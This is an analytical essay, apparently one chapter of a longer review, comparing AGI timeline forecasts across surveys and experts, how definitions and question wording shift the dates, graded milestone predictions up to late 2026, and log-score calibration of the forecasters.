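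Ng told Ford that much of the talk of superintelligence rested on "very naive and very simplistic extrapolations". In 2024 he said AGI was many decades away or more, if it meant AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive or writing a doctoral thesis. He argued that companies promising it within a few years were using much lower standards. At the start of 2026 he proposed a test in which a judge assigns several days of computer work and compares the machine with a skilled professional. The test doesn't require driving, so a machine might pass it much sooner than the many decades he estimated in 2024.

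### Who moved, and who is known to have moved

The eight cases give little support to the idea that the people closest to large models saw what was coming and moved to earlier dates first. Hinton, Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun worked for Google or Facebook in 2018, and Ng had led AI groups at Google and the Chinese company Baidu. Three of those five now give earlier dates, compared with one of the other three. If LeCun had stayed at 50 years, the proportions would be almost equal. Kurzweil also had little room to move earlier, and Bengio, whose views changed as much as anyone's, had stayed entirely in academic research.

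The researchers' 2018 views on neural networks fit the changes in their estimates somewhat better. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis all expected AGI to come from learning systems of roughly the kind they were building, so they had reason to bring their dates forward when those systems improved quickly. Marcus thought such systems lacked something essential, and better chatbots didn't supply it. Ng is an exception, because he also expected neural networks to remain central but has kept to a long timeline.

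Ford kept every 2018 guess anonymous except Kurzweil's and Brooks's, so the size of most of these changes can't be known. For everyone else, the starting point is a remark in an interview, which may differ from the year they gave Ford privately, if they gave one. For example, a researcher who now says 2029 would have moved their estimate nine years earlier if their anonymous guess was 2038, but 89 years earlier if it was 2118.

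Publicity is another problem, because newspapers report it when a famous scientist says AGI is close, but seldom when one says it is still fifty years away. Four of the eight researchers here have moved their estimates earlier. The share for the whole panel could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the remaining 15 interviewees has done so, to 83%, if all of them have. Money may also influence what people say in public. Fortune notes that predictions of early AGI help justify enormous spending on computing, and Hassabis runs one of the labs doing the spending. But LeCun's company depends on language models not being enough, and Brooks sells warehouse robots that compete for attention with humanoid ones.

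When the interviews came out, Ford told Axios that AI was "an unsettled field. It's not like physics." He wrote about AI again in *Rule of the Robots* (2021), but he does not seem to have repeated his poll. Asking all 23 people the same question again would show how far their estimates have moved since 2018. Only Ford could make that comparison, because the original answers were private, and it would be incomplete because five people declined to give a year the first time.

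## Why estimates from different years do not measure the same thing

If Ford asked the same 23 people his question again, their answers would show how much their views had changed only if each person meant the same thing by AGI both times. Comparing different forecasters is even harder because most of them define their own milestone. In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected forecasts that people had revised after METR's report on Anthropic. People use "timelines" for all of these forecasts, which included one for AI that could replace human researchers, one for superintelligence, and a warning that AI might take over within a year.

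### The definitions side by side

A definition of human-level AI involves several choices. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) made four of these choices explicit in Müller and Bostrom's definition. The machine must handle 95% of the occupations on the official US list, do each as well as the median person paid to do it, need no more than six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as the person. Someone interested in unemployment might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, but require the skill of the top tenth of workers at any cost. Few forecasters had been this precise, so Muehlhauser warned that they might have been predicting "radically different things".

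| Year | Source | Term | What AI must do | Could software alone do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Depends on "most" |
| 2016–23 | Grace and colleagues | HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| 2016–23 | Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
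| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | None used | 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, as well as a typical human | No |
| 2018 | Ford | AGI | Undefined, beyond "a true thinking machine" | Unclear |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Human-level AI | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | Probably not |
| Since 2020 | Metaculus, easier question | AGI | Pass several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | Yes |
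| Since 2020 | Metaculus, harder question | AGI | Also pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car | No |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | Change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Unclear |
| 2025–26 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Be worth more to an AGI company than all its human software engineers | Yes |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Be worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Yes |
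| 2026 | LEAP | AGI | Outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | Yes |
| 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | The kinds of mental tasks people can typically do | Yes |
| 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | The full range of human mental abilities | Probably |

The definitions became more demanding between the polls of 2012–13 and the survey of 2016, but they have not changed steadily in one direction. Those from 2025 and 2026 are demanding in other ways, although none of them clearly requires a robot.

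Forecasts can also carry conditions that others omit when quoting them. LEAP's median of 2050, for example, assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median expert gave this an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The overall probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The panel's conditional probability was 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so the overall 50% year would be about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the medians may come from different people, but it makes LEAP's gap with the AI Futures Project even wider.

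### Every task and every occupation

The best evidence for the effect of wording comes from the ESPAI surveys, in which AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different versions of a question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues reported a forecast 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Earlier surveys also found a large gap, of 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

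Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first had to estimate when four jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, would be automated, and name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have led them to give later dates, as it may have done in Walsh's survey. They may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

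Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The occupations that respondents named as likely to be automated last offer little support for this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Building and repair work was not in the top five. AI researchers know the difficulties of their own work better than those of plumbing, and the survey had them think about such difficulties just before they gave a date.

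### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer, as it had in 2016, asking half of the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. The table shows the median answers from 2023, which come from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
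| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When people were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, they gave a date 20 years away. When people were asked for a probability instead, they gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. One possible reason is that asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that the event is coming, whereas someone asked about the next ten years can write zero. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

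### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Turning thousands of answers into one date also requires choosing how to combine them. Averaging the years themselves gives unusable results, because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean wait until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities that respondents' fitted curves give for each year, while Adamczewski took the median of those probabilities.

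If seven people in ten give a 2% chance of full automation by some year and the other three give 90%, the mean is 28% and the median is 2%. A confident minority raises the mean for early years, as in the 2016 survey, while a minority of firm sceptics lowers it for late years. The mean also barely changes when sceptics are much firmer, since forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%.

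Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight, because he regards them as two versions of one question.

| Method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, where the published figure is 2116.) The year 2843 comes from averaging. Most respondents thought full automation was nearly certain by 2500, but enough still gave it almost no chance to keep the average below 80% for centuries.

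The estimate moves from 2047 to 2073 mainly because it includes the answers about occupations. Taking medians changes the 50% year very little, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are better than averages. He is moderately confident about pooling the answers to the two questions. The 2073 figure is a fair summary of what respondents think if those answering the two questions had the same event in mind, but it mixes the dates of two events if some were picturing employers replacing their staff. His best argument for pooling is that AI Impacts already combines the two forms of answer, which also differ.

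He also had a practical reason. He looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and 13 gave neither. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers mostly see the earlier date and don't learn that a very similar question produced a date 69 years later.

His preferred summary gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with no 50% year. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys. If it also adopts his pooling method, comparing the new date with 2047 would be misleading, because much of the difference would come from the change in method.

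The next table compares the effects of wording and format with the changes over time.

| What differs | Gap between the 50% years |
|---|---|
| Every occupation or every task, 2023 | 69 years |
| 99% or 90% of paid tasks, done by specialised systems, 2018 | 25 years |
| Asking for probabilities or for years, every task, 2023 | 17 years |
| Same question about every task, 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
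| Same question about every task, 2016 and 2022 | 1 year |

### Had AGI arrived by December 2026?

People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that by September 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, while in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

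Robots were much less capable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists household tasks among those at which people keep their advantage.

AGI was close by Legg's definition, which ignores physical work. AI could already do research tasks that most people could not attempt. But Minimal AGI requires breadth, and AI was still failing more than a quarter of the 90-minute tasks in late 2025, even though Mertens and colleagues required only minimally sufficient quality. Newer systems would have done better. Legg gave a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, which implies that he thought it had not yet happened.

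Müller and Bostrom's definition is harder to apply. One respondent could not say what "a typical human" was, but was eventually persuaded to answer the survey. The phrase could set a very low standard, since a typical human can't practise law at all. In everyday English, "profession" often means law or accountancy rather than cleaning or bricklaying, and most such work happens on a screen. On these readings, the definition was arguably satisfied by the end of 2026.

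The stricter reading seems closer to what the pollsters meant. If "professions" covers all occupations and the comparison is with people who do the job, AI had not reached HLMI, because many jobs, such as nursing, electrical work and cooking, require working with one's hands. Even in a desk job, tasks depend on one another. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. AI that checks its own work would do better, but competent employees check their work too.

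By ESPAI's definition, the answer is clearly no. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls "every task" a very high bar and notes that it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. If machines can't do even one common job better and more cheaply than people, such as wiring a new house, the definition isn't met. The best counterargument is that respondents were to consider feasibility. For individual tasks, AI Impacts counted something as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could achieve it within a year of deciding to. A lab that put everything into robotics could perhaps wire a house, but it would also have to manage every other physical job, and nobody had shown anything close to that.

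The time between these milestones therefore depends heavily on how quickly robotics advances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work: it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. These reasons don't apply to physical work such as plumbing, so a forecaster can expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and ESPAI's HLMI in the 2040s without contradiction, unless they also think that automated researchers would solve robotics quickly.

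### Did timelines shorten because the bar dropped?

Estimates moved earlier partly because forecasters changed what they were estimating. One of Cotra's main reasons for an earlier date was that she had lowered the bar for the AI she was forecasting. The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance by 2061 of AI that could do every task, including physical ones such as an electrician's work, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI that can do research on computers, such as designing experiments. The two dates are 34 years apart, but an unknown share of that gap comes from the difference in tasks.

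But easier definitions can't account for all of the change. Researchers moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, though the definition stayed the same. Metaculus forecasts for the harder question moved even further, though it still includes assembling the model car. An easy target also doesn't guarantee an early date, since LEAP excludes physical work and its median is still later than the 2023 ESPAI median for AI that can do every task.

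### Does the bar rise whenever AI clears it?

Many people who expect AGI soon make the opposite complaint, that sceptics change the definition each time AI meets it. Chess and Go are familiar examples.

Muehlhauser described how a definition of AGI can seem to get stricter when it hasn't changed. If AGI means matching people in nearly every occupation, AI will reach human level in some occupations long before others. By the time it matches people in the last one, it will probably be far better than them at most of the rest. Someone who focuses on the abilities AI already has will think it passed human level years ago, while someone who focuses on what is missing will say it isn't there yet. The second person will name a different missing ability each year as AI gains the ones named before, and may look evasive despite using the same definition throughout.

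AI had not met the older survey definition when the stricter one appeared in 2016, so that change wasn't an example of moving the bar either. But the human standard can rise even if the definition stays the same. ESPAI's HLMI must outperform "human workers", but the definition doesn't specify workers of which year. If accountants become twice as productive by using AI, a machine may have to beat accountants who use AI. LEAP avoids this by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025. However, it asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so panellists who are slow to admit it could delay the date.

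To show that someone raised their standard, a critic would have to point to an achievement that the person named in advance and then refused to accept. Brooks comes close with driverless taxis, which he still doesn't count because remote staff sometimes help them. Most authors and researchers in this period never named an achievement in advance, so the accusation usually can't be tested.

### Asking the same question again

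Repeating a question word for word is the best way to separate changes of opinion from changes of definition. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all of its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts even kept a mistake in the question about every task, which used 40 years where the others used 50, because correcting it would have made the surveys harder to compare.

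The results support a smaller and more recent change than the headlines of 2026 suggest. The one-year change in the date for every task between 2016 and 2022 is too small to be meaningful, since AI Impacts later moved the 2022 figure from 2059 to 2060 by improving its code and data cleaning. In 2023 the 50% year moved 13 years earlier for every task and 48 years earlier for every occupation, but the 10% years for both were slightly later than in 2016. Researchers had become more confident that HLMI would arrive by the middle of the century, but not that it would arrive in the next few years.

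Surveys that use the same wording can still sample different groups of people. In 2016, estimates from respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America differed by 44 years, so the mix of respondents mattered. By 2023, estimates from respondents from Asia were only 11 years earlier than everyone else's, which makes the mix less of a concern.

People may picture different things when they read the same wording. A researcher who read "unaided machines" in 2016 may have imagined a robot, while one who read it in 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, may have imagined a chatbot. This could explain some of the 13-year change. AI Impacts could find out by asking respondents to describe the machine they had in mind.

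## Milestones that fell due, and what they say about the surveys

Nobody can score most AGI forecasts yet, but many of the forecasters also predicted when AI would reach smaller milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. By December 2026 many of those dates had passed, and AI had reached some of the later milestones decades early. Grace and colleagues planned for this kind of check in 2016, when they wrote that the milestones due within a decade would provide "ground-truth evidence" about how reliable experts were.

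### The 32 milestones of 2016

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. Each respondent saw only a few tasks, and at least 24 people gave a date for each. They gave 20 of the tasks a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds in three years. They gave the latest date to mathematics research, 43 years away.

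In June 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded all 32 milestones and judged that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six were late. Only Angry Birds was later than the date by which the experts had been 90% sure AI would do it.

Alexander was most impressed that the experts had predicted AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023, which is when he thought it first did. The published paper gives 2026. He probably used plain medians of the answers instead of the paper's averaged curves. Adamczewski points out that such choices are judgement calls, and here they affect how accurate the experts look. Alexander's main table lists eleven milestones as reached. At least nine of them came before the paper's 50% year, and most of these early ones involved language or code. Only about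 four others, three video-game tasks and laundry, were overdue. So by the paper's dates, the experts' forecasts already looked somewhat too late in 2023.

### Eight milestones in December 2026

| Milestone | 50% year in the paper | Alexander's median | Year reached | Error against the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | Not by June 2023 | At least 4 years late |
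| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 | 1 year early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | 2020 | Not by June 2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2021 | Apparently not by mid-2026 | At least 4 years late |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 | 3 years early |
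| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2051 | By 2026 | At least 24 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2066 | 2026, arguably | 33 years early |

Several of these grades are open to dispute. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, including a World Series champion, and all three people judging the milestones accepted that as enough, although it never entered the tournament. Alexander was the last to check the two video game milestones, and AI may have reached them since. The question was also about feasibility, and a leading lab might have been able to master Angry Birds years ago had it tried, in which case the milestone was not late. The laundry entry relies on *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, which in July 2026 still counted household tasks among people's advantages. Alexander's first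 table also counts transcribing accented speech in a noisy room as reached, but his later ones don't.

The Putnam date is an inference. The Putnam is for undergraduates, but the closest evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal. By September 2026, AI was solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades, so it could presumably match the best Putnam entrants.

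The last milestone is more demanding than its label suggests, since it requires AI to come up with theorems as well as prove them "routinely and autonomously". By August 2026 there was little doubt about the proving. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that news of AI in mathematics was arriving almost daily. But the best-known results settled questions that people had posed, so they are weaker evidence that AI could choose worthwhile theorems itself.

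The two largest errors in the table are also weaker evidence about the whole survey than their size suggests. A milestone forecast for 2050 can be scored by 2026 only if it came early, and nobody will know if one is late until after 2050.

The 20 milestones due by mid-2026 are a fairer test. According to Alexander's main table, AI had reached nine of them with three years to go. The other eleven were four video-game tasks, two robot tasks, and five tasks involving language, speech or images. If AI has since managed those last five and none of the others, the total is 14 out of 20. Respondents had given each milestone at least a 50% chance of being reached by then, and gave some milestones a much higher chance, so well-calibrated forecasters would expect more than ten successes but fewer than 20. If the total is 14, the 2016 panel did quite well over ten years, and its serious mistakes were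 about mathematics.

### The same questions in 2022

The panel's success may have been partly luck. AI Impacts repeated the questions word for word in summer 2022, and the new answers were much less accurate. By June 2023 Alexander counted nine milestones as reached, all earlier than the median forecast. Eight had come before the year by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance.

Three of the nine milestones had been met before the survey began. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. If respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive before their 10% year. Eight already have, which is far too many, although the five that ChatGPT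 met amount to one surprise. Respondents also ranked the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to manage them and the order in which it did.

Alexander suspects that people answer according to how hard a task sounds, whatever year it is. He compares this to Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts of human-level AI are always about thirty years away. In 2016 respondents put tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years off, which was about right. In 2022 they gave similar estimates for tasks that AI could already do or was about to do. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved back by three years, half the time that had passed.

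Mathematics was an exception. According to Alexander's figures, the 2022 respondents moved the Putnam date 24 years earlier, to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier, to 2037. Their Putnam forecast was close, but their forecast for theorems was still about a decade too late.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the December 2024 survey. One question was about unsolved mathematical problems on a par with the Millennium Prize problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054.

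In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It had taken 21 months instead of almost thirty years.

The researchers answered just before the field changed. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), at first a handful of people tested AI on mathematical problems whose answers they already knew. They were only beginning to go further by 2024, and the turning point came in the summer of 2025.

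People who followed the subject closely didn't get much warning from the usual tests either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad showed little about progress. The five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. That was a fair reading of the contest, but within a year AI had disproved the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. On 1 August 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, OpenAI announced ten advances on long-standing open problems at once.

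Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. He calls that forecast "woefully off", though one miss proves little. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw rapid progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

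### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

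| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
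| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and made the first two forecasts as a member. He was more optimistic on both than most of the other forecasters. AI passed his FrontierMath figure a year early. He had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030.

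Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score is doubling and has just risen from 2% to 4%, the next results will be 8%, 16% and 32%, but someone who sees that rise may expect 6% next. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected both errors, by the end of 2025.

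His ranking of the groups doesn't hold for every question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's forecasters when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expected AI to manage 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and experts expected 3.4-hour tasks. By then superforecasters expected progress at least as fast as experts did, perhaps because they had noticed how far AI had outpaced their earlier forecasts.

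The verdict on company leaders depends on which statements are counted. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions and found only one correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
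- Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it doesn't distinguish a prediction that came true six months late from one that was decades off. Even so, forecasts about jobs have often erred in the opposite direction from forecasts about benchmarks.

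*AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. A preliminary update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in July 2026 put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### From milestones to AGI dates

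Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, programming and revenue may well be underestimating its progress toward AGI. The case is strongest for LEAP, whose panelists underestimated progress on FrontierMath and later gave 2050 as their median date for AGI. The 2024 survey's respondents also misjudged something much closer to their own expertise than the arrival of human-level AI.

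Doubts about benchmarks weaken this argument only a little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects evidence that test scores exaggerate ability. In one study, models were far better at finding the faulty file from a bug description when the software was part of a well-known benchmark, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But models could not have memorised the answers to open problems, because nobody had found them yet.

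A more serious problem is that the graded milestones are not a fair sample of what AGI requires. Forecasters can only be scored on tasks with a clear result, and those are also the tasks developers can most easily train AI to do. A proof or a FrontierMath answer is either right or wrong, and checking it is quicker than judging whether a business plan was wise or a research direction worth pursuing. Redwood Research had already found a large gap of this kind within software. If AI improves much more slowly on tasks that are hard to check, a record built from checkable ones will make AGI look closer than it is.

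HLMI by definition requires every task, so its date depends on the last ability to arrive. If nine of ten required abilities come twenty years early and the tenth comes on time, HLMI still comes on time. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of publishable theorems by 2059 and of HLMI by 2061, as if a machine that could prove such theorems would be almost ready for everything else. AI began proving them about 33 years early, when it still couldn't do most physical work. The respondents had misjudged how hard mathematics was compared with everything else, so it would be a mistake to move their HLMI date 33 years earlier as well.

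Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's long-running study of AI similarly concluded that the technology "is not yet paying its way", and also found that scaling is reaching its limits. Todd, by contrast, thinks all four sources of progress he identified in 2025 are still working. Slow economic effects count more against early dates for transformative AI than against those for AGI, since adoption can lag behind capability.

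The milestones are therefore most relevant to forecasts of AI that does research or other work on a computer, and they suggest that the later dates in those forecasts were too late. For forecasts of a machine that can do every job, the laundry milestone may be a better guide than the Navier–Stokes one, and the 2016 panel expected it too early.

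## Which authors proved well calibrated

Nobody can yet say whether the AGI forecasts in these books were well calibrated, because by most definitions AGI had not arrived by December 2026. But the forecasts are precise enough to work out how well each author and panel would do if AGI came early or late.

A probability distribution is the easiest kind of forecast to score because it gives some probability to whichever year turns out to be right. With a single-year forecast, we can measure only how far it was from the actual year. If AGI arrives in 2031, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 will be off by two years, but that won't show how confident he should have been. Christian declines to give dates in *The Alignment Problem*, so there is no forecast to score.

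The 18 guesses in Ford's list are all about one event, so they aren't separate tests, and nearly all of them can miss on the same side even if everyone reasoned well. If AGI arrives in 2035, one guess will have been too early and the other 17 will have been too late because of the same surprise.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −1 and 25% scores −2, so each halving of the probability lowers the score by one point. A probability of 1% scores −6.6, and 0% scores minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset.

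Exaggeration also lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If they report 70%, their expected score is −0.88. If they report 90% to sound more decisive, it falls to −1.10, because the 30% chance of a much lower score outweighs the 70% chance of a slightly higher one.

### What the forecasts implied for the end of 2026

Müller and Bostrom's combined medians were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 and 50% by 2040. A straight line between those points rises about 2.2 percentage points a year and reaches 19% in 2026. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey gave a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2061, which works out to 11% in 2026 by the same method. Their forecast for automating every occupation didn't reach 10% until 2036, so a line from zero in 2016 gives only 5% in 2026.

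The table extends these lines to 2030 and adds two later forecasts from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, and Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with a strong record.

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2026 | Chance by end of 2030 | Score if AGI arrives by 2030 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, combined | 19% | 28% | −1.8 | −0.5 |
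| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 13% | 19% | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| 2016 survey, every task | 11% | 16% | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| 2016 survey, every occupation | 5% | 7% | −3.8 | −0.1 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | under 1% | 1% | −6.6 | −0.01 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | not given | 31% | −1.7 | −0.5 |

AGI's failure to arrive by the end of 2026 does not by itself make any of these forecasts look bad, because an event with a 19% chance fails to happen about four times in five.

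The superforecasters took the biggest risk. They would outscore Müller and Bostrom's respondents by about half a point if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, but trail them by almost five if it does. Anyone who now gives AGI more than about a 9% chance of arriving by 2030 should expect the respondents polled in 2012–13 to outscore the superforecasters, who answered ten years later. The comparison is not quite fair, because the XPT question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and he might be slow to do so.

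The interpolated figures are also rough, because the lines join medians that may come from different people and nobody's real forecast rises in a straight line. The wording of the question matters more than the interpolation. AI Impacts puts the 50% year in the 2016 survey anywhere from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the question was framed. The published estimate of 2061 is near the early end of that range.

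### If AGI arrives in 2029 or in 2045

Forecasters at the end of 2026 took both dates seriously. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the next table, a forecast is "late" if its date falls after AGI arrives. Tegmark's book reports two poll medians, about 2055 and 2047.

| Forecast | 50% year | If AGI arrives in 2029 | If AGI arrives in 2045 |
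|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | exact | 16 years early |
| Müller and Bostrom, combined | 2040 | 11 years late | 5 years early |
| Tegmark's polls | 2047 and 2055 | 18 and 26 years late | 2 and 10 years late |
| 2016 survey | 2061 | 32 years late | 16 years late |
| Ford's mean | 2099 | 70 years late | 54 years late |
| Brooks | 2200 | 171 years late | 155 years late |

Kurzweil's date will be closer than Müller and Bostrom's median if AGI arrives before the middle of 2034, which is also Alexander's 50% year. It will be closer than the 2016 survey's estimate if AGI arrives before 2045, and closer than Ford's mean if it arrives before 2064.

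The combined median from 2012–13 does well in both columns, which complicates the criticism that the sample included too many AGI-conference attendees. The most-cited researchers' median of 2050 would be 21 years late if AGI arrived in 2029. If it arrived in 2045, the combined median would be five years early and the most-cited researchers' median five years late. An unrepresentative panel can still be closer to the truth if the people it over-represents understand the subject better, or if they are optimists in a field that happens to move quickly. One arrival date isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

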